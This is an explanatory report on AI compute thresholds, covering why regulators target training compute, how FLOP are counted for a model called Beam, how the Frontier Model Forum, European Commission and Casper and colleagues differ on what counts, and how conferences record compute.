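# Compute limits on dangerous AI capabilities and the estimates they depend on

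## Why limiting compute could limit dangerous AI

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build and run AI models. Since 2023, governments have begun to set compute thresholds in AI law. A developer who uses more compute than the threshold to train a model takes on legal duties, such as telling a regulator about the model or testing it. Some researchers want to go further and forbid training above a certain amount of compute.

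Compute limits target dangerous capabilities, which are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or hacking without human direction. Supporters hope that these capabilities take an enormous amount of compute to produce, and that this much compute is expensive and hard to hide. If so, a government that controls compute also has some control over who gets the capabilities. How much compute a given capability takes is uncertain, and much of the disagreement over compute limits is about that number.

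### Measuring compute

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the same speed, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in several American laws. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, equates 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years.

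A model uses compute at two stages. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards, each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

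Training a model takes more compute than running a single copy, but running models for all their users takes more than training them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a Google estimate that inference used 60 per cent of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Inference can be spread over many small sites, however, while a large training run concentrates its chips in one or a few places. Lawmakers have targeted this concentrated compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found that they all attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

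A compute limit depends on the compute requirement of a capability, which is the least training compute with which anyone can reach it at a given date and with a given budget for running the model. The requirement falls over time as methods improve. It also depends on the running budget because a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it computes for longer on each question. The running budget has become more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute on each answer, although larger initial training runs still help.

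### Why compute gives governments a handle

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. A government could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is the most promising one to control, for four reasons.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a power supply. Such a building can cost billions of dollars.

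Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can refuse or cut off access to it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. But once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the original user loses nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

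Compute is also measurable, because inspectors can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

Finally, very few companies can make the hardware. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. In the summer of 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still counted only three producers of the fast memory in AI chips. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

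Sastry and colleagues rate each input and the finished model on all four properties. These ratings are their judgement, and nobody has measured the properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
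| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column explains why a government might want to step in before a model exists. Most industries face rules on how people use a product, and the authors expect such rules for AI as well, but doubt that they would be enough for the worst risks. The owner of a trained model may publish the file, or a thief may steal it, and each copy can then run on a modest number of chips that no regulator knows about. The harm can also spread beyond the people who have the model, as when someone shares a pathogen design that it produced. Barnett adds that treaties face a further problem, because a state that has trained a dangerous model and then deleted it cannot reliably prove to its rivals that no copy remains.

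AI chips may be a little harder to detect than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but had tied only 15 per cent of the total to particular facilities. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and using public sources, so a government with legal powers would presumably do better. But identifying a chip's buyer does not establish where the chip is, and finding out what it is being used for is harder still.

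### The argument in steps

Call the dangerous capability K and its compute requirement X. The case for a limit then runs as follows.

1. K needs at least X FLOP of training compute.
2. Few actors can gather X.
3. The authorities can see those who do.
4. So a rule that applies at X reaches everyone who could build K.

Belfield explains that regulators can use compute because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts. Regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

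The first step is only the claim that K cannot come from less compute than X. A model that has K but took less than X would refute it. A huge model that turns out to be harmless would not, though restricting such models is a drawback of the rule, discussed later. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Transformer reports an Epoch AI analyst's view that OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. X therefore has to be the amount of compute that the most efficient developer who might try would need, which is harder to know than what a typical developer needs.

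The second step holds at the very top of the compute range but is weaker below it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, excluding salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Few organisations will spend $70 million on one model, but a great many could spend $7 million. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, but the group above any fixed threshold grows. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model past 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and on past trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold as this happened, so that it always caught just a few models. Raising it limits the regulator's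 workload but undermines the argument, because if K needs X, a threshold above X no longer covers everyone who could build K.

As for the third step, an outsider looking at a data centre cannot tell whether a training run is happening inside. Most large data centres rent their chips to many customers for many purposes, so regulators depend on what developers and cloud companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed every run it should have. Heim and Koessler list external verification as one advantage of regulating by compute, since a cloud company could confirm a customer's usage without looking at the model itself. Such checks are possible in principle, but no government has yet built a system to carry them out.

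Barnett reduces the argument to two conditions. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and models that developers can train below the compute threshold must stay harmless. Governments can improve monitoring with money and inspectors, but inspection won't reveal whether models below the threshold are harmless.

The training compute needed to reach a dangerous capability is rarely known well. Heim and Koessler describe three imprecise steps from compute to risk. Training compute predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, through a fitted formula called a scaling law. Loss predicts capabilities only roughly, because some abilities improve in apparent jumps while loss falls smoothly. Capabilities in turn predict risk, which also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Work after the main training run can raise capability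 by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year as methods improve, and published estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold.

Proposals for outright bans suggest how wide the uncertainty is. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that name a figure for total training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Some of that gap must come from different attitudes to risk, since a more cautious author will pick a lower number from the same evidence. But the evidence does not rule out either end. The numbers already in law are hardly better supported. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology-policy think tank, finds no strong technical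 basis for them and points out that the White House first adopted 10²⁶ when no model on the market had reached it.

Some dangerous capabilities may require too little compute for any general limit to help. Specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. A limit low enough to cover them would also restrict many other people. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will need other methods for dangerous models of this kind. They also warn that controls on small-scale compute would intrude on privacy, and recommend against them.

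### Two ways to get the limit wrong

A compute limit misses dangerous models if it is set above the compute that dangerous capabilities actually require, and it burdens harmless models if it is set far below. Estimates of that requirement that are wrong by a factor of ten are only modestly wrong by the standards of this field.

Suppose that capability K actually requires 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and the law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer could then train a model with K using any amount of compute between the two figures, without any obligations under the law. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training a model with K would cost $7 million, while the law would apply only to developers who spend $70 million. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about twenty months. The leading companies could therefore have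 K for more than a year and a half before one of their runs reached the threshold, and the companies behind them could have it without oversight for even longer.

Now suppose that K needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁵. The limit covers every model that could have K, but it also covers every model between the two figures, for no benefit. Between 10²⁶ and 10²³ FLOP, each tenfold cut in the limit brings in several times as many models on average. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only a few had passed 10²⁶. Developers whose models could not cause a catastrophe would still have to carry out audits and write reports and risk plans, a burden the Center for Data Innovation calls a compliance tax.

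On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it would raise costs for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also noted that the threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models. The concern about costs is fair. The comparison with leading models is a weaker objection, because the threshold should depend on how much compute a dangerous capability needs. If some dangerous capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP, then 10²⁵ is the right threshold even if the largest models use far more.

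A compute limit set too low is easier to notice and correct than one set too high. Developers who are regulated unnecessarily will complain at once, and a government can exempt them. The European Union's AI Act already allows a developer above its threshold to argue that a model poses no systemic risk. A dangerous model that falls below the limit may go unnoticed until somebody uses it, and if its developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall them. This is a reason to set the limit below the estimate, though not as low as possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, but that waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. How far below the estimate a limit should be depends mostly on what happens to a developer who crosses it.

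### Reporting, testing and prohibition

Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. They also propose that, other things equal, stricter duties should have a higher threshold.

A reporting requirement depends least on an accurate estimate of X. Filling in a form is a small burden for a developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run. The regulator can therefore set the threshold ten or even a hundred times below the best guess at X without doing much harm, and only needs to be confident that X is not below the threshold. Over time, regulators can also use the reports to see how much compute went into which models, which they would need to know to estimate X better.

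The estimate has to be more accurate when crossing the compute threshold triggers a test for dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler call this use of compute an initial filter: compute identifies the models worth testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A threshold set ten times too low wastes some tests, and one set a hundred times too low would probably require more tests than qualified people could run. Setting it too high is worse, because dangerous models below it are never tested.

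Whatever the compute threshold, testing a finished model also has the drawback that the model already exists. To address this, Belfield outlines requirements that would tighten over time. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment before starting, and eventually get approval in advance, as rocket launch operators do. At that last stage, a regulator would refuse some runs based on a prediction, and the rule would be close to a prohibition.

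A prohibition requires the most accurate estimate of X. If the limit is too high, developers may lawfully build what the law is meant to prevent, and if it is too low, society gives up useful and harmless models that no later test can clear. The ban also makes a misplaced limit harder to correct, because nobody trains the models that would show whether it was in the right place. A regulator would want to know X to well within a factor of ten in both directions and to keep updating the estimate, which nobody can do today.

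Proposals to ban large training runs tend to set two compute thresholds, a lower one for oversight and a higher one for the ban. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two proposals forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵. A third, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, forbids it above 10²⁴ and monitors from 10²². In each proposal, the hundredfold gap between thresholds lets authorities observe what models can do before the ban applies. Some proposals also limit computing speed. One of the two that forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a cluster at that speed would take about three years to reach the forbidden total.

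Barnett disagrees with Heim and Koessler, though less about compute than about what happens after training. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should generally determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, because tests are a better basis for that decision. Relying on tests works if the developer can keep a dangerous model secure during testing. Barnett thinks such a model may be prohibitively difficult to contain once it exists. If so, the decision has to be made before training, when only an estimate of X is available.

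*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and about half of the company's compute goes to serving customers. Such a cap would slow progress towards every capability at once, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much compute any particular capability needs. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee that a particular capability will stay out of reach.

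## Counting the compute used to train a model

To apply a compute threshold, developers must be able to measure the compute used in their own training runs. The two standard methods are to count the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires and to calculate how many operations the chips performed. The European Commission accepts either method from developers who need a figure for the AI Act.

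The AI company Reflection released Beam in November 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Beam is a useful example because Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the inputs for both methods.

### Counting operations

Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the model makes a forward pass, in which it predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the cost of each. In the forward pass a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two calculations of about the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameter and one to carry the error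 back to the previous layer, so it costs 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but does not use them all at once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts and use eight per token, so about 23.4 billion parameters are active at a time. The idle ones do no arithmetic, and only the active ones belong in the formula. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

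6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. Using total parameters instead of active ones gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 21 times too high and enough to move Beam from well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to well above it. People can easily make this mistake because the Commission's guidance defines the parameter count in this formula as the total. However, the guidance offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

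The token count has to include repeats. Beam's training data contains 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model was trained on many of them more than once. Counting only the distinct tokens would give a compute estimate of 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 40 per cent too low.

The formula also leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones in the same text. Reflection puts this at about 2 per cent of the total for Beam's main run. The share is larger when a model trains on very long texts.

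### Counting chips and hours

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs.

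Reflection used 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days and takes the peak speed of each as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the figure from the first method. Reflection reports that utilisation was 21 per cent when the run was going smoothly. The average over all training steps, including the slow periods after each restart, was 18 per cent. At 18 per cent, the total falls to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still 40 per cent too high.

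Lost time accounts for most of the remaining difference. The run stopped and recovered 103 times. Each recovery typically took about ten minutes, and the run also lost whatever it had done since the last saved copy. Reflection also used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days. In all, only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into steps that are part of the finished model. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is within 10 per cent of the operation count. The last few per cent probably come from rounding and from averages taken over different parts of the run.

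| How someone might count Beam's main training run | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Operations, using distinct tokens (wrong) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations, using active parameters and all tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips at 18% utilisation, productive time only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips at 18% utilisation, all 21.9 days | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips at an assumed 30–50% utilisation | 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips at peak speed | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
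| Operations, using total parameters (wrong) | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Reflection calculates utilisation by multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the tokens processed per second, then dividing by peak speed. The utilisation figure therefore already includes the operation count, so the two methods more or less have to agree once lost time is removed. An inspector could not use this agreement as an independent check on a developer's number. Chips and hours alone do provide a ceiling, since 6,144 chips running at that peak speed for 21.9 days cannot do more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

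A chip has several peak speeds because it calculates faster with less precise numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports utilisation against the same peak for all runs, including those that used the faster 8-bit format. A reader who multiplied that utilisation by the 8-bit peak, which is usually about double the 16-bit peak, would overestimate the compute by about a factor of two.

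Outsiders usually have to assume a utilisation figure, and the usual assumptions fit mixture-of-experts models poorly. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1, a dense model that Meta trained on H100 chips. In the experiments in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilisation fell from 35.7 per cent with one expert to 22.0 per cent with 32, and the runs with 32 experts typically took 1.69 times as many chip-hours. The *Olmo-core* paper explains that the chips have to read every expert's parameters from memory and pass tokens back and forth between machines, which is work that a FLOP count leaves out.

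The Commission's worked examples assume that chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, Beam's main run would come to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and appear to cross the European threshold. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the speed their chips actually reach. *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates its figure for the AI Act by multiplying the average speed in each phase of training by the chip-hours in that phase. The total was 5.7 × 10²² FLOP from about 250,000 hours on A100 chips, which ran at roughly 20 per cent of peak on average.

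### What else goes into a model

All the figures for Beam so far cover pretraining, the main run on general data. Developers also use a lot of compute before and after pretraining, and some of that work uses as much as the main run.

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training adjusts its parameters to raise those scores. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token for each attempt, with 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) also counts the compute used for scoring, which is close to zero when a simple rule checks the answer but a noticeable share of the total when another model grades it.

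Post-training, the stage after pretraining, used to take too little compute to matter. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that it was 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the total for three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier open model. For Beam, however, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of pretraining.

That chip-time is hard to convert into FLOP. At peak speed, the chips would have done 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At pretraining's 18 per cent utilisation, reinforcement learning would have used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as pretraining. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because four to five chips generated attempts for every chip used to train the model on them, and a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory instead of computing.

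The operation count gives a lower figure. Reflection's system generated over 100 million attempts. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, these would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP if they averaged 10,000 tokens, and 1.9 × 10²⁴ if they averaged 100,000. The total would reach 1.0 × 10²⁵ only if they averaged about 550,000 tokens, more than double the 256,000-token cap that Reflection put on answers when it tested the model during the run. The formula leaves out some computation, because the model had to reprocess a long attempt from the start whenever its parameters had changed since the previous step. Although Reflection has published a lot, the plausible range is still wide, from around 6 per cent of pretraining compute to somewhat more than half of it.

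Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read text byte by byte. The main training took about 1,430 chip-hours, and generating the data took about 2,190, including an allowance for text bought from outside models.

Many projects start from an existing model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a Swiss open model, reports about 2 million chip-hours of further training, which used roughly 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Training the first Apertus from scratch had used about 5 gigawatt-hours.

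In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may take little compute to train, but only because the teacher has already been trained. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and the widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute that went into R1.

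Developers also use compute on experiments and abandoned runs. The whole Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million chip-hours, four and a half times what its logged training runs used. Epoch AI found that final training runs also made up a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when preparing to go public.

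The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Reflection did this for reinforcement learning on long texts but did not need to in pretraining.

### Three sets of counting rules

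How much of this counts toward the total depends on whose rules are used. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its recommendations for measuring training compute in a short *Issue Brief*. Casper and his co-authors, who work at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, proposed seven principles, partly to correct that brief. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the AI Act. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

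The hypothetical project below shows how much the three can differ. FLOP figures are in units of 10²⁴, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ appears as 10.

| Activity | FLOP (10²⁴) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
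| Training a teacher | 4.0 | Not mentioned | Exempt | Counts |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 3.0 | Exempt | Mostly exempt | Counts |
| Repeated calculation to save memory | 1.0 | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| **Total** | 18.5 | **8.5** | **10.5** | **18.5** |

The same model is below the threshold by the Forum's rules, just above it by the Commission's and far above it by those of Casper and colleagues. (The Forum's total treats anything its brief doesn't mention as uncounted.)

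The Forum wants a compute count that tracks what the model can do. Its brief therefore excludes the compute used to recalculate intermediate results, which doesn't make a model more capable, and the compute used on discarded versions, because nothing from them ends up in the final model. Developers may also ignore minor operations, as long as the approximations together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best one in each period, such as every six months.

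Casper and colleagues are more worried about gaming, because a law that bases duties on a compute count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the count leaves out. They would therefore include all the compute the developer uses on the way to the final system, even multiplications by zero, and require an itemised report that an auditor can check. They would exclude the compute behind freely available models and data, unless the developer itself released them shortly before starting the project. They would also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would penalise developers for being careful.

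The European Commission had less freedom to decide what to count, since the preamble to the AI Act already includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exemptions. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts in full, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. If the developer built on an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts too. Testing is exempt, as are experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. Safety training seems to count, because it changes the parameters.

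The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, but the Commission tolerates much larger errors. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For the invented project, whose true total under the Commission's rules is 10.5, a developer could in good faith report anything from about 8.1 to 15. The margin is reasonable given how hard it is to measure the compute used in reinforcement learning, but it means that a developer whose true total is near 10²⁵ could report a figure on either side of that threshold.

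The exemption for teacher models is harder to defend. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft for counting the compute used to train them. But under the final text, published in July 2025, compute used to train a parent model for distillation "need not be included".

Beam shows how much this could leave out. Reflection used its four weeks of reinforcement learning to train two expert versions of the model, one on coding, mathematics and similar tasks and the other on safety and conversation. To make the model it released, it took a copy saved before either expert existed and trained that copy to imitate both. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the two experts are parent models, so most of the largest stage of Beam's development by chip-time would not be counted. Only the imitation stage and the text that the experts wrote for it would remain. The Forum's brief includes all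 the computation when a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, but it is unclear whether imitation is a form of combining. Under the seven principles, the experts clearly count.

Reflection presumably had engineering reasons for this design, and Beam is probably below 10²⁵ FLOP on any plausible count of its pretraining and reinforcement learning. But a developer close to that threshold could use the same design to get under it without making its model less capable. Publishing the synthetic data could also lower the invented project's count from 10.5 to 8.5 with no loss of capability, since the Commission exempts publicly accessible data.

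The best counting rules depend on what the count is for. A limit on dangerous capabilities should reflect how much compute the next developer would need to get the same result. By that test, Casper and colleagues are right to count a teacher model's compute, at least where no equally good teacher is free to download. The Commission and the Forum have the better case for excluding abandoned runs, because a competitor who learns what worked can skip the failed runs. They are also right to exclude repeated calculation, which a developer with more memory could avoid.

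It is even more important that the limit and the estimate behind it count compute by the same rules. Suppose researchers study published models, count only pretraining, and conclude that a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP. If a law sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP but also counts teacher models, experiments and synthetic data, it will cover models whose pretraining used perhaps half that amount. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because if the estimate includes the teacher model but the law does not, a developer can reach the capability through distillation and stay below the limit.

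### How accurate outside estimates are

Many developers publish less than Reflection, and some publish almost nothing. The compute figures cited in public debate for their models are estimates by outsiders, mainly Epoch AI. Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they could be, and each grade corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Epoch AI's grade | Margin either way | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
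|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI gives an estimate its top grade when the developer has reported all the inputs, or all but the utilisation, and its middle grade when more is unclear. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the middle grade. Epoch AI knew that training took one week on one V100 chip, but the developers had not stated the numerical precision, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the lowest grade because OpenAI did not publish the inputs, and Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

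When there are not even second-hand reports of a model's compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It averages the results over many tests to get a steadier estimate. The method assumes that the model's developer is about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as Llama 3. A developer that has better methods, or that trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), will appear to have used more compute than it did.

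Estimates made this way are also useless for finding out how much compute a capability needs, because they already rely on an assumption about that amount. Epoch AI labels them so that researchers can exclude them from such studies.

Epoch AI's total for a model includes the compute used for pretraining and for any existing model it was built on, but Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A model can therefore have a lower figure in Epoch's database than under the AI Act, even when both figures are correct.

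An outside estimate can show a regulator that a model is far below a threshold. If Epoch AI confidently puts a model at 10²³ FLOP, it is very unlikely to have used 10²⁵. Outside estimates are much less useful close to a threshold. A model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP could have used 30 times less than the European threshold or more than the American figure of 10²⁶, and only the developer's own records can narrow that range.

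## Checklists and forms that record a model's compute

Outside estimates of a model's compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, because outsiders must guess at numbers that the developer already has. If developers routinely recorded those numbers in the same format, most of the guesswork would go away. The records could also show which amounts of compute have been associated with which dangerous capabilities, and that information is more important for setting a compute limit than any single count. A regulator with such records for a few hundred models could look up the least compute that had been enough for a given task.

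Existing records fall well short of this. Research conferences, the European Union and some American states all require forms, but designed them for other purposes, and the compute entries are often vague, optional or missing.

### What conferences ask researchers to record

The best-known checklist is from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Authors answer each question about their paper with "yes", "no" or "n/a", briefly justify the answer, and attach the checklist to the end of the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist.

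In Question 8 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper describes the processors, memory and running time well enough for someone else to repeat each experiment. Under the guidelines, they should also give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed. None of this has to be in FLOP. An older NeurIPS template included a question about whether authors had reported "the total amount of compute", but it didn't specify a unit either.

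Papers may answer "no" to question 8 of the checklist. *Field Codes for Distributed Coupling Samplers and Certified Empirical Transport* (2026) does so and promises to add the details after acceptance. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) answers "yes", names the chip, reports that each run used between one and seven of them, and gives training times, but leaves out the compute used in preliminary development. This is a good answer by the standard of the checklist, though a reader who wanted a FLOP count would still have to work out how many chips each run used and guess their utilisation.

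Many papers don't fully describe the hardware they used. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) searched 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing for details of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Only 49.6 per cent named an identifiable GPU model, and 38.5 per cent gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. A reader would also need the running time to calculate a FLOP count from these details.

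*Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argued for stricter reporting. It found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three AI conferences in 2021, including NeurIPS, stated its compute unambiguously. The sample was small, and some prize-winning papers are mathematical and involve no large model. But the article also observed that NeurIPS did not strictly enforce its request for compute figures, and that authors typically described only their hardware and training setup.

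The article recommends that authors report the total FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format, since a chip's speed depends on it. It calls hardware and training time alone "not an acceptable substitute". It says that counting earlier experiments as well would be more rigorous but harder. Part of the difficulty is that profilers, programs that measure what a computer does while it runs, sometimes counted too many operations and sometimes too few. The article therefore asks the makers of standard AI software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, to build in an automatic count.

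Its most important argument for policy is that reporting compute could give early warning of new capabilities, including dangerous ones. If enough researchers report both compute and performance, others can work out how performance changes with compute, then extend the trend in compute to estimate when those capabilities might appear. This requires good records of performance as well as compute, and because some abilities appear in jumps, ordinary test scores would give only a rough warning.

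CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, introduced a separate compute form in 2026 and required every author to submit it. Only the hardware description was compulsory, and the organisers expected it to take about five minutes. Authors could optionally report the compute behind their main result, which was expected to take another 10 to 15 minutes, and the total for the project, including failed attempts. The organisers offered awards for filling in more of the form. In a later clarification, CVPR let authors withhold even the hardware details if they explained why, and listed competitive considerations among the acceptable reasons.

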